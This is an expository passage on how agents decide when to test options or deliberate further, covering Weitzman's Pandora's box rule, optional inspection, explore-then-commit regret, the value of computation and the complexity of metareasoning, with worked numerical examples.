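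Such a search is practical because small runs take so little compute. One run with a billion parameters uses as much as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. But predictions for models much larger than those tested depend mostly on *ε*, the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and training text. Lourie and colleagues' estimates of *ε* varied widely from one sample of 128 runs to another, even when the fitted curves agreed closely at the sizes tested.

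Lourie and colleagues applied the method to an old question about whether a language model should rescale its internal numbers before each processing stage ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. The fitted curves predict that it stays ahead at every larger size if the two designs share the same *ε*, but that post-norm eventually overtakes it if each design has its own. They couldn't tell from the small runs which assumption was right, so they chose pre-norm because it had done better in those runs and was easier to tune.

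## Testing an option before committing to it

An agent can test options before committing to one, for example by training small models to compare two designs, running a trial on a sample of the data, inspecting the options more closely, or running a simulation. Testing takes time or money, and it helps only if the result could change what the agent does. An agent with several options has to decide which to test first, when to stop testing, and whether to take an option it hasn't tested.

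Suppose an agent must choose between two programs to process a large set of records. Program A will save $100 if it can read the records and nothing if it can't, with equal chance. Finding out costs $10. Program B will certainly work, but it is equally likely to save $60 or $40, depending on how fast it runs. Timing it on a sample costs $2. If the agent picks either program without testing, it will save $50 on average.

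### Reservation values

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), Weitzman solved a general version of this choice, which he called Pandora's problem. An agent faces several closed boxes. It knows the cost *c* of opening each box and the probability distribution of the value *v* inside, and the values are independent. It can open boxes in any order and stop at any time. It then keeps the best value it has found, but it can't take a box it hasn't opened. Weitzman also allowed for delays, which the examples here leave out.

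Suppose the agent already has a value *y* that it can keep. If it opens one more box and then stops, its average gain over keeping *y* is

E[max(*v* − *y*, 0)] − *c*.

This gain shrinks as *y* rises, because the box has less chance of holding something better. The box's *reservation value*, *s*, is the value of *y* at which the gain is zero:

E[max(*v* − *s*, 0)] = *c*.

For program A, this gives 0.5(100 − *s*) = 10, so *s* is 80. For program B, only the higher value can exceed a reservation value between 40 and 60, so 0.5(60 − *s*) = 2 and *s* is 56.

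Weitzman proved that the best policy has two rules:

1. If the agent opens another box, it should open the one with the highest reservation value.
2. It should stop when the best value it has found exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box.

The agent should therefore test program A first. If A works, the agent stops with a net $90. If A fails, the agent tests B as well and keeps $38 on average after paying for both tests. Overall, it averages $64. If it tested B first, it would then test A regardless of the result, and would average $63.

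Each box's reservation value depends only on that box, so A's would still be 80 if the agent added ten more programs to the list.

A later proof by Robert Kleinberg, Bo Waggoner and Glen Weyl helps to explain why the rule works. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) builds on it. In the proof, a hypothetical investor pays for every test. In return, if the agent takes an option worth more than its reservation value, the investor receives the excess. For program A, the investor pays $10 and receives $20 half the time. On average, the investor breaks even if the agent always takes an option that turns out to be worth more than its reservation value, and loses money otherwise.

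With this arrangement, the agent pays for no tests, and its share is at most $80 or $0 from A and $56 or $40 from B. If it always ended up with the larger share, it would average 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 48 = $64. Without the investor, the agent would receive its own share plus the investor's gain or loss. The investor can't gain on average, so no policy can earn more than $64, which is what Weitzman's rule earns.

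### Why a long shot can come first

A reservation value doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. If program A saved $40 when it failed instead of nothing, its average value would rise from $50 to $70, but its reservation value would still be $80. An agent that gets a poor result can try another option, so the order of testing depends on the chance of a result good enough to end the search.

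Weitzman illustrates this with two technologies that a company could develop to make the same product. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, give a version without delays:

| Technology | Possible savings | Cost to develop | Average net saving alone | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 100 or 55, equal chance | 15 | 62.5 | 70 |
| Omega | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 | 20 | 28 | 140 |

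The company should develop omega first, even though alpha looks better in every ordinary respect. If omega succeeds, the company doesn't have to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. This order saves 78 on average. Starting with alpha saves only 75, because omega would be worth developing whatever alpha turned out to save, so the company would always pay for both.

For a strategy that either succeeds, with probability *p* and payoff *R*, or yields nothing, the reservation value is

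*s* = *R* − *c*/*p*.

When all the strategies have the same goal, *R* is the same for each, so the agent should start with the one that has the highest probability of success per dollar. Suppose a solved puzzle is worth $10. March_dl04 costs $4 to run and has an 85% chance of solving it, while a quick solver costs $1 and has a 30% chance. The reservation value is $5.29 for March_dl04 and $6.67 for the quick solver. If the solvers' chances are independent, trying the quick one first earns $5.15 on average, and trying March_dl04 first earns $4.80. Running a solver is also how the agent tests it, and the agent can't use a solution it hasn't found, so Weitzman's requirement to open a box before taking it is always met.

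### Taking an option without testing it

The requirement doesn't fit program B, because the agent could start using it without testing it. Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied what happens when the agent may take an unopened box. If program A fails, B is the only option left. The agent will use B whether it saves $60 or $40, so the $2 test can't change the decision. Testing A and then taking B untested if A fails earns $65 on average, $1 more than following Weitzman's rule.

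Doval gives each option a second number, the *backup value*. This is the sure payoff, *b*, at which the agent is indifferent between testing the option and taking it untested:

E[max(*b* − *v*, 0)] = *c*.

The left side is the average loss that a test would prevent by revealing that the option is worth less than the sure payoff. For program B, 0.5(*b* − 40) = 2, so *b* is 44. For program A, *b* is 20. An agent choosing between one option and a sure payoff should act as follows:

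| What the agent should do | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the program untested | sure payoff below 20 | sure payoff below 44 |
| Test the program | between 20 and 80 | between 44 and 56 |
| Keep the sure payoff | above 80 | above 56 |

If A fails, the agent has nothing in hand, which is below $44, so it should take B untested. At the start, the agent can treat untested B as a sure $50, because only the average matters to it. Since $50 is between $20 and $80, it should test A.

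The agent should pay up to $25 to test A. Without a test, it would earn $50 on average from either program. If it knew for free whether A worked, it would earn $100 from A half the time and $50 from B otherwise, an average of $75.

### When the order depends on what the agent finds

Doval proves that when testing is optional, no rule that scores each option separately and follows the ranking is always best. In one of her examples, a student has offers from three schools and can visit any of them at a cost of 0.25 per visit. The table uses her numbers, except that school X's middle value is 2 instead of 1.5, because at 1.5 two of the orders compared below would tie.

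| School | Possible values | Average | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 (5%), 2 (28%), 0 (67%) | 1.07 | 5 |
| Y | 5 (25%), 2 (50%), 1 (25%) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Z | 3 (50%), 0 (50%) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The student should visit X first and accept it if it is worth 10. If X is worth 0, the student should visit Z next, although Y has a higher reservation value. Visiting Z next earns 2.63 on average, compared with 2.56 for visiting Y next. If Z is also worth 0, the student can accept Y without a visit, because Y is certain to be better.

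If X is worth 2, the student should visit Y before Z, which yields 2.69 rather than the 2.63 from the reverse order. Y's backup value is also 2, so the student no longer gains by accepting Y without a visit. The best order for Y and Z therefore depends on what the student finds at X.

Another paper called *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2022) reports that two groups independently found that there is always a best plan that changes its order at most once. The agent follows a fixed order until it finds a value above a threshold, then uses Weitzman's rule for all the remaining options. If it never finds such a value, it ends by taking one particular option untested. In the example, the fixed order is to test X, then test Z, then take Y untested.

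Finding the best order in which to test options can be very hard when there are many of them. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that computing the best plan is NP-hard. A method that always did so in polynomial time could also be used to solve SAT puzzles in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The problem is NP-hard even if every option is worth 0, ½ or 1. They proved this by showing that a method for finding the best order could also determine whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, a problem known to be NP-hard. If every option is worth either 0 or 1, the best plan is easy to compute.

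### Deciding in advance which options to test

An agent can avoid this difficulty with a simpler plan that is nearly as good. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg define a *committing policy* as one where the agent decides at the start which options it will never test and which it will never take untested. The agent also fixes the order of the tests. It can still stop early, and it does not commit in advance to taking a particular option.

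There is no reason to reserve more than one option to take untested, since the agent would always prefer the one with the highest average. With *n* options, there are therefore only *n* + 1 policies to compare. One tests everything by Weitzman's rule, and each of the others reserves a different option. The agent can evaluate a policy by treating the reserved option as a sure payoff equal to its average value. The two programs give three policies:

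| Reserved option | What the agent does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tests A, then tests B if A fails | $64 |
| A | Tests B, then takes A untested if B is worth only $40 | $53 |
| B | Tests A, then takes B untested if A fails | $65 |

Here the best committing policy is also the best possible plan. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that with any number of options, the best committing policy earns at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best possible plan earns. With two options, it earns at least 80%.

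A pair of options based on one of their examples shows that the four-fifths guarantee can't be improved. The first option is worth 1 or 0 with equal chance, and testing it is free. The second is worth 100 with a 1% chance and nothing otherwise, and testing it costs 0.495. The best plan tests the first option. If it is worth 0, the agent takes the second untested, which is worth 1 on average. If it is worth 1, the agent tests the second, since it can keep the 1 if the test fails, and earns 1.495 on average after the testing cost. The plan earns about 1.25 on average. A committing policy fixes in advance whether the agent will test the second option or take it untested, and no such policy averages more than 1, about four-fifths of what the best plan earns.

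Beyhaghi and Kleinberg suspected that four-fifths was also the right figure for more than two options, and Beyhaghi and Cai later proved it. Sudipto Guha and colleagues had already proved it in 2008 for options with a finite number of possible values. They were studying how a wireless device should choose a channel, and researchers working on search problems didn't notice their result for years.

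Beyhaghi and Cai also found an *approximation scheme*, as did Fu and colleagues. The agent chooses a margin below the best possible payoff, such as 1%, and the scheme finds a plan within that margin in polynomial time. But the computation can grow very quickly as the margin shrinks, so a committing policy may be more practical.

### Testing when the same choice recurs

An agent that faces the same choice many times can use its early tasks as tests. In the simplest method, called *explore-then-commit*, the agent tries each of two options on *m* tasks, then uses the one with the better average result on all remaining tasks. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives the example of a company that shows visitors two versions of its website and later keeps the more profitable one.

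They measure the cost of not knowing the better option by the *regret*. This is the amount the agent would earn by using the better option on every task, minus what it actually earns on average. Suppose there are *T* tasks, and the options' average rewards differ by a gap Δ. Individual rewards follow a normal distribution around each average, with a standard deviation of 1. The regret is then

*R* = Δ · [*m* + (*T* − 2*m*) · Φ(−Δ√(*m*/2))],

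where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The agent loses Δ on average each time it tests the worse option, which it does *m* times. The second term covers the chance that the worse option does better in the tests, in which case the agent loses Δ on each of the remaining *T* − 2*m* tasks.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 tasks. A gap of 1 is roughly the difference between March_dl04 and Eureka, which solved 85% and 40% of random SAT puzzles. A gap of 0.2 is more like the difference between solvers that succeed 65% and 55% of the time.

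| Tests of each option | Regret if the gap is 1 | Regret if the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 26 | 500 |
| 100 | 100 | 174 |
| 283 | 283 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

The best number of tests is 23 when the gap is 1 and 283 when it is 0.2. An agent that runs only 23 tests when the gap is 0.2 will choose the worse option about a quarter of the time. If it runs 283 tests when the gap is 1, it wastes most of them, because the better option is obvious long before the last test.

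When *T* is very large, the best *m* is roughly 4 log(*T*)/Δ², so halving the gap means about four times as many tests. If *T*Δ² is above about 30, the regret with the best *m* is at most

(4/Δ) · log(*T*Δ²/4.46) + Δ.

But the agent needs to know Δ to choose *m* this way, and it usually doesn't know how different the options are until it has tested them.

It can instead let the results determine when to stop. In one method from Garivier and colleagues, the agent alternates between the options until their average results after *n* tests each differ by more than

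√(4 log(*T*/(2*n*))/*n*).

With 10,000 tasks, the required difference is 0.92 after 25 tests of each option, 0.40 after 100 and 0.08 after 1,000. If the observed difference matched the true gap, the agent would stop after about 22 tests of each option for a gap of 1, and about 290 for a gap of 0.2. Both are close to the best fixed number of tests for that gap, although the agent didn't know the gap.

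### What the agent loses by committing

An agent can keep comparing its options indefinitely. A fully adaptive rule chooses again on every task, using all the results so far. One common rule, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each option's average result and chooses the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options the agent has used less. An option that did badly at first can therefore get another chance, but the agent uses it less and less often if it keeps doing badly.

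Garivier and colleagues worked out the smallest regret that each kind of method can achieve when *T* is very large. In every case, it is some constant times log(*T*)/Δ.

| Method | Constant if the agent knows the gap | Constant if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of tests, then commit | 4 | none |
| Test until the results are clear enough, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Never commit | 1/2 | 2 |

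A fixed number of tests has no constant when the gap is unknown, because no single number works well for every gap. For the other methods, committing doubles the regret whether or not the agent knows the gap. An agent that has committed can't switch back if its chosen option starts to do badly, so it has to test for longer beforehand to make a wrong choice rare.

This comparison assumes that the agent divides its tests equally between the options until it commits. Without a restriction like this, an agent could follow a fully adaptive rule on every task and count all the tasks as tests. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) makes the same point, that explore-then-commit methods can't have a worse lower bound than other methods if the agent may choose its tests by any rule.

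The doubling also applies only to very long series. In simulations with a gap of 0.2, Garivier and colleagues found that testing until the results were clear and then committing did very well on short series. Other methods did better only when *T*Δ² was much larger than 10. With that gap, *T*Δ² reaches 10 at 250 tasks, so an agent with a few hundred tasks may lose nothing by committing.

The relative loss from committing can also be smaller when there are more options. If one of *K* options is best and the others are equally good, a well-designed method that commits has at most about 1 + 1/√(*K* − 1) times the smallest possible regret. This multiplier is 2 for two options, 1.5 for five and 1.33 for ten.

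### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

Weitzman's rule takes the probabilities as given. Suppose the agent believes program A has a 90% chance of working, but the true chance is 50%. It expects to earn $90 by taking A untested and only 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 − 10 = $85 by testing A with B as the fallback. So it skips the test and earns $50 on average instead of $65. It would do the same with any estimate above 80%. An overconfident agent can therefore skip the test that would have exposed its overconfidence. This matters for agents like the language models that overestimated their chances on coding tasks.

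An agent can estimate the probabilities from past cases. Beyhaghi and Cai's survey cites a result by Hu Fu and Tao Lin that an agent with *n* options needs a number of past observations roughly proportional to *n*/*ε*² to come within *ε* of the best average payoff, so halving the permitted loss takes about four times as many observations. An agent that repeatedly faces the same options can also start without past data. Khashayar Gatmiry and colleagues found a method whose total loss grows with the square root of the number of tasks, so the average loss per task shrinks towards zero.

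The agent may also learn about the probabilities during a single search. For example, if one program runs slowly, the agent might expect less from similar ones. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that reservation values still give the best policy for a large class of learning rules.

### When one test carries information about another option

Weitzman's proof also assumes that the options are independent. Suppose instead that both programs depend on how tidy the records are. If the records are tidy, A works and B saves $60. If they are untidy, A fails and B saves $40. Each program considered alone has the same chances as before, so the reservation values are still 80 and 56.

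The agent should now test B first, because the $2 test also shows whether A will work, so the agent can skip the $10 test of A. If B is fast, the agent takes A untested and nets $98. If B is slow, it keeps B and nets $38. This averages $68, whereas testing A first and falling back on B now averages $60. The agent couldn't discover this from reservation values, because each is calculated from one option alone.

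Many strategies have related results, since a puzzle that one solver can't solve is often hard for others. This makes the best plan for testing them much harder to find. According to Beyhaghi and Cai's survey, Shuchi Chawla and colleagues showed in 2020 that an agent may need exponentially many past cases to learn a plan that comes anywhere near the best one. A good plan is easier to find if the order of tests is fixed. When the agent wants to minimize its total cost, including the cost of the tests, efficient methods can find a fixed-order plan whose cost is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible for such plans.

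### When a test reveals only part of the value

A real test can also be wrong. Suppose program A always passes its test if it works on the full set of records, but also passes with probability *f* if it doesn't. An agent that takes A after a pass and B after a fail earns 65 − 25*f* dollars on average. If *f* is 0.2, this is $60. If *f* is 0.6, it is $50, the same as taking B without a test. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem when comparing machine-learning programs, because even running both didn't reliably identify the better one.

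A test may also have several stages, such as a quick check followed by a longer trial. If the agent must complete every stage before it can take the option, a version of Weitzman's rule still works. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl showed that each option has a reservation value that changes as the test proceeds, and the agent should always continue with the option whose current value is highest. If the agent can take an option after any stage, the rule no longer works in general. T. Tony Ke and J. Miguel Villas-Boas found that the best policy can then be complicated even with two options and a sure payoff.

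Weitzman's rule also assumes that the agent has time for as many tests as it wants, and he lists a deadline among the complications he left out. The rule puts omega first only because the company can still develop alpha if omega fails. A company with time to develop only one technology should choose alpha, which saves 62.5 on average after costs.

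## When further deliberation is worth its cost

An agent can also think for longer before it tests or commits to anything, for example by running another simulation, computing more features of the puzzle or rereading a program's code. But estimating a strategy's chance of success takes time that the agent could have spent on an attempt, so at some point it has to stop estimating and act.

### The value of one more computation

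In 1952, I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality. A Type I agent follows the rules of decision theory, however much work it takes to find out what they require. A Type II agent also takes the time and effort of that work into account. In 1968, Good proposed using this idea to control a chess program's search, and James Matheson pointed out that an agent can value a calculation like any other source of information. Eric Horvitz developed the approach in the 1980s for problems such as medical decisions, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used it to control a program that played the board game Othello.

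The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the final choice from one more computation, minus its cost *c*:

E[value of the best choice afterwards] − value of the best choice now − *c*.

If a computation can't change the choice, its value is −*c*, however much the agent would learn from it. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) explains that Russell and Wefald's full definition also includes the gains and costs of the later computations the agent would do.

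*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A computer must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Using the ventilator unnecessarily could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure, a delay could lead to cardiac arrest. The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a certain threshold.

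The computer's medical model has 37 linked variables. Calculating the probability exactly could mean solving 144 subproblems at about 12 seconds each, or 29 minutes on a computer of the time. But the method also gives upper and lower bounds on the probability, and the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. Suppose the threshold for recommending the ventilator is 0.3, and after 72 seconds the bounds are 0.45 and 0.70. Both bounds are above the threshold, so the computer can already recommend the ventilator. The remaining 28 minutes of computing wouldn't change the recommendation, and the delay could harm the patient.

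### Simulating options before choosing one

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, studied a general version of this problem. An agent must choose one of several options and can first simulate any of them, at a cost of *c* per simulation. After each simulation, it either runs another or stops and takes the option with the highest estimated value. It tries to maximize the average value of the option it takes, minus the total cost of its simulations. Hay and colleagues call this a *metalevel decision problem* because the agent chooses among computations instead of actions.

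Suppose one option is certain to be worth 0.5. The other is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the agent considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *s* simulated successes and *f* simulated failures, Bayes' rule gives an estimated success rate of

(*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2).

The agent's estimate of the unknown option's value starts at 1/2. The first simulation is equally likely to raise it to 2/3 or lower it to 1/3. The agent then takes the unknown option, worth 2/3 on average, if the estimate rises, and the sure 1/2 if it falls. The expected payoff is 7/12, which is 1/12 more than without simulating, so one simulation is worth running if it costs less than 1/12.

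### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

The calculation above assumes that no more simulations will follow the first. An agent that reasons this way every time follows a *one-step policy*, which Hay and colleagues call "myopic". It is quick to compute, but it can miss the combined value of several simulations.

In the example, an agent following the one-step policy never runs a second simulation, however little computation it takes. Suppose the first simulation succeeded, so the estimate is 2/3. Another success would raise it to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2. The sure option would not be better in either case, so the agent concludes that a second simulation is useless and stops.

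Two failures in a row would lower the estimate to 2/5, and the agent would then gain 0.1 by switching to the sure option. The probability of two failures is 1/6, so the average gain is 1/60. The agent runs the second extra simulation only if the first fails, so it runs 4/3 extra simulations on average. Continuing is therefore worthwhile if each one reduces the agent's payoff by less than 0.0125.

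The loss can be large when each simulation subtracts little from the payoff. If each subtracts 0.001, the one-step policy earns 0.582 on average, while an agent that always ran nine simulations before choosing would earn 0.605.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step policy runs a computation, the best policy would also run one, because a single computation followed by a choice is already better than stopping. However, the one-step policy can stop too early.

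### How much deliberation can be worth

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. An agent that averaged more computations than this would do better to choose immediately.

In the example, simulations can reveal at most the unknown option's success rate. An agent that knew the rate would take the unknown option whenever the rate was above 0.5, averaging 0.75 in those cases, and would otherwise take the sure 0.5. Its overall average would be 0.625, which is 0.125 more than it would get without the information. If each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.01, the best policy runs at most 12.5 simulations on average.

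There is also a limit on the number of simulations in any single case. When the sure option is worth *λ*, the best policy runs at most

*λ*(1 − *λ*)/*c* − 3

simulations. With *λ* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.01, this is 22. The reason is that each new result moves the estimate less than the one before. After *n* simulations, one more can add at most *λ*(1 − *λ*)/(*n* + 3) to the expected value of the choice. This is 1/12 at the start and exactly 0.01 after 22 simulations. From then on, no single simulation can be worth more than it costs. A longer series can't be worthwhile either, because its last simulation would never pay for itself and the agent should drop it. The same is then true of the one before, and so on back to the first.

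Some problems have no such limit. In another example from Hay and colleagues, the sure option is again worth 0.5, but the unknown option's success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the rate is 2/3, and each failure halves them, so only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures matters. If each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.005, the agent should continue until that difference reaches two in either direction.

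When successes and failures are equal, the agent is in the same position as at the start, except that it has spent money on simulations. Stopping won't recover that money, so if starting was worthwhile, continuing is too. Each further pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of returning the agent to this position, so there is no limit on how long a run can last. The agent eventually stops with probability 1, after 3.6 simulations on average.

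Perfect information is worth about 0.083 in this example, which is less than the agent gives up by running 17 simulations. Under the best policy, the agent runs at least 18 about 0.15% of the time, so it sometimes gives up more to make a decision than perfect information would have been worth at the start.

### Ranking options and using bandit rules

Hay and colleagues show that an agent making metalevel decisions cannot rely on giving each option a score and always examining the one with the highest, though this works with reservation values when the agent must test an option before taking it. In their example, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal chance. Finding out either value reduces the payoff by 0.2. The agent already knows the value of a third option. The table gives the average net payoff from each order for two values of this third option.

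| Value of the third option | Examine A first | Examine B first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

If the third option is worth 0, B is better than it whether B's value is high or low, so the agent can fall back on B without examining it. If the third option is worth 1, the agent would switch to it on finding that B's value is low, so examining B is more useful. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score that depends only on the option itself can't rank them correctly both times.

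Rules such as UCB, which the previous section applied to repeated tasks, have a different weakness here. They are designed for *bandit problems* like those tasks, in which every trial earns a real reward, so trying an option that looks poor usually means earning less on that trial. A simulation usually takes the same effort whichever option it tests, and only the final choice earns a reward.

Suppose option A has succeeded in 700 of 1,000 simulations and option B in 6 of 10. In a bandit problem, trying B again probably means giving up some reward. An agent that is only simulating should simulate B next, because one more result could barely change its estimate for A. Bandit rules therefore allocate too few simulations to options with low estimates. They also don't specify when to stop, because they are designed for an endless series of trials.

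Hay and colleagues tested these rules on choices among 25 options with unknown success rates. Their best method, which they call "blinkered", considers any number of further simulations but assumes they will all be about the same option. It did much better than both the one-step policy and UCB, even when they gave UCB a good stopping rule.

They also changed a Go program to choose which first moves to simulate by estimating the value of information instead of using a bandit rule. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the new version won 64% of its games against the original. Part of the improvement came from stopping early on some moves and saving the unused simulations for later ones.

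### Deciding how to decide

These examples ignore the time the agent spends deciding which simulations to run. Hay and colleagues show that an agent choosing between one option of known value and one of unknown value can compute the best policy in time proportional to 1/*c*², where *c* is the penalty for each simulation. If *c* falls to a tenth of its value, planning which simulations to run can take a hundred times as much work. The agent then needs to decide whether that planning is worthwhile, which takes more thought, and so on without end.

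This *infinite regress* has long troubled economists who want to describe people with limited ability to calculate. If people choose actions imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, it seems inconsistent to assume they choose perfectly how much effort to put in. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) looks for a model in which this assumption is consistent.

In one of his examples, an agent chooses between $100 and a payment that is nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent understands the rule but doesn't know whether the number is prime, so it can choose now or try to find out first. It may not know how long finding out would take, or whether its calculator can do it. It could buy a book of algorithms to help it choose a method, but it may not know whether the book is worth reading. Each way of reducing its uncertainty adds another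 option with its own uncertainty.

Lipman asks whether there is a complete set of options, meaning one that already contains every way of resolving a doubt about any option in it. Adding levels one at a time doesn't always produce such a set, even if it goes on forever. At each level, the agent can investigate only the levels below, so a procedure that does one calculation about the first level, then the second, and so on through all of them doesn't belong to any level.

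Lipman therefore continues the sequence beyond its infinite first stage, using the transfinite numbers of set theory. He proves that the sequence eventually reaches a complete set if there is some limit on how many levels a single computation can draw on. The ordinary infinite sequence is enough if this limit is finite, each computation has finitely many possible results, and the number of steps is bounded. An agent with a deadline and a real computer probably meets these conditions.

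Once the set is complete, the agent takes whichever option seems best to it, which may be to act immediately. An economist can therefore consistently describe an agent as both limited and choosing the procedure that seems best to it. The infinite sequence is part of the economist's reasoning, and the agent doesn't have to go through it.

This is less help to the agent itself, which still doesn't know how much of its time to spend thinking. Lipman's proof doesn't show how to construct the complete set, and it takes the agent's first impressions of its options as given, although they may be badly wrong. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure.

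### How hard it is to schedule deliberation

Finding the best way to deliberate can be very hard, even with only one extra level. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this for three simple kinds of *metareasoning* (reasoning about which reasoning to do) in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*.

The first is dividing time among several problems. A newspaper has five hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much money it would save in each city for any amount of time spent there. Its best plan is to spend three hours on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units of money. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan because the third city's routes need a lot of work before they improve much.

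Conitzer and Sandholm show that this problem is NP-complete, so it is about as hard in general as solving SAT puzzles. The difficulty comes from algorithms that produce nothing until they have run for some time. If each extra hour always helped less than the one before, the best division would be easy to compute.

The second problem is choosing which options to evaluate when there isn't time to evaluate them all. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, or not dig. It has five hours for tests, which take two hours for gold, three for silver and two for copper. Given the chances and values in the example, it should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should use the remaining two hours to test for gold, which is worth more. If it doesn't, it should test for copper, which is less valuable than gold but much more likely to be there. Finding the best first test is NP-hard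 in general, even if each option takes only one step to evaluate and is worth −1, 0 or 1.

In the third problem, the agent must choose a limited number of tests to find out what situation it is in. This is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Most computer scientists think the hardest of these problems are harder than SAT. Part of the difficulty is that each result can change which test should come next, so a plan has to cover a huge number of possible sequences.

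Conitzer and Sandholm don't intend these results as an argument against metareasoning. Like the halting theorem, the results concern methods that must handle every case. An agent may face only easy cases or accept a nearly optimal plan.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues study agents that plan while the world keeps changing, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At every step, the agent either improves its plan or acts on the one it has. They prove that finding the best times to think is at most polynomially harder than making the full plan.

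But in the proof by Lin and colleagues, the agent runs its planning program to the end, records every stage and then works out when it should have stopped. By then it has done all the planning it was trying to avoid. They know of no general way around this without further assumptions about the planner. They conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical and that deciding how much time to spend on it leads back to the regress.

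They therefore tested a one-step approximation. The agent assumes that another round of planning will improve its cost estimates by no more than the last round did, and it plans again if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of planning. In a 100-by-100 grid where winds push the agent around, they compared this approximation with simpler rules, such as planning for a fixed number of rounds at the start.

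In one version of the grid, an agent following its initial plan built up about ten times the penalty, on average, of an agent with the best plan by the time it reached the goal. The one-step method did better there than every simpler rule, whatever penalties the researchers set for thinking and acting. It did poorly in a version where the wind moved the agent while it was thinking, usually away from the goal. In a new place the agent had no record of earlier improvements, so it had to plan again to get one, and meanwhile the wind could blow it to another new place. In that version, planning for one to three rounds at the start and then only acting was close to the best possible approach.

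Lin and colleagues also tried having the agent look several rounds ahead, which should have made it less likely to stop too early. The agent performed worse, because errors in each predicted round carried into the next. Looking further ahead helps only if the agent can predict the results of its thinking fairly well.

### Dividing time between planning and doing

In some tasks, an agent can plan first to make the later work faster. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the total time into three parts:

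*t* = *t*ₑ + *t*ₘ + *t*ₘₘ.

Here *t*ₑ is the time spent doing the work, *t*ₘ is the time spent planning it, and *t*ₘₘ is the time spent deciding how long to plan.

Suppose a job takes 36 minutes without planning and 36/(1 + *m*) minutes after *m* minutes of planning. Five minutes of planning reduces the work to six minutes, for a total of 11. Eight minutes of planning reduces the work to four minutes but raises the total to 12. The agent should stop planning when another minute would save less than a minute of work.

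If the agent needs one minute to work out that it should plan for five, the whole job takes 12 minutes, still much less than 36. Horvitz and Breese treat the time for this extra step, *t*ₘₘ, as a small constant because the agent can apply a formula that someone has already worked out. This one further level of the regress therefore adds little time.

They use the same approach to decide when to stop refining an answer. Suppose the value of the answer after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*kt*), and each second costs *c*. The agent should stop after

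ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*

seconds, or immediately if *c* is at least *k*. With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, this is 9.2 seconds, and the net value is 0.23. If the cost of time doubles to 0.08, the agent should stop after only 2.2 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02.

To use these formulas, the agent must know how planning affects the work or how quickly an answer improves. If *c* is 0.08 and the agent believes *k* is 0.2 when it is really 0.1, the agent will think for 4.6 seconds instead of 2.2, and the time spent will cancel out almost all the value of the answer.

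### Practical ways to end the regress

An agent can stop deliberating about how to deliberate by following a fixed rule. For example, SATzilla's designers set a one-minute limit on computing features, so the program doesn't have to calculate a limit itself. Horvitz and colleagues similarly suggest working out control rules in advance when doing so in real time would take too long. If someone spends ten hours designing a rule and an agent uses it 10,000 times, the design time averages 3.6 seconds per decision. But a fixed rule can't adapt to cases its designer didn't expect.

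An agent can also learn from experience when to stop deliberating, much as people learn which strategies suit which problems. Callaway and colleagues use the fact that the benefit of further thinking, before subtracting its cost, normally lies between the benefit of one more computation and the benefit of perfect information. Their method estimates this benefit as a weighted mixture of these and similar quantities, subtracts a multiple of the cost, and adjusts the weights until its decisions earn as much as possible.

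They tested it on a task where the agent predicted which of two outcomes would occur. The agent earned 1 for a correct prediction and lost 1 for a wrong one, and it could run up to 29 simulations before predicting. The learned policy earned at most about 5% less than the best possible policy at every simulation cost they tried, and on average 20% more than the one-step policy.

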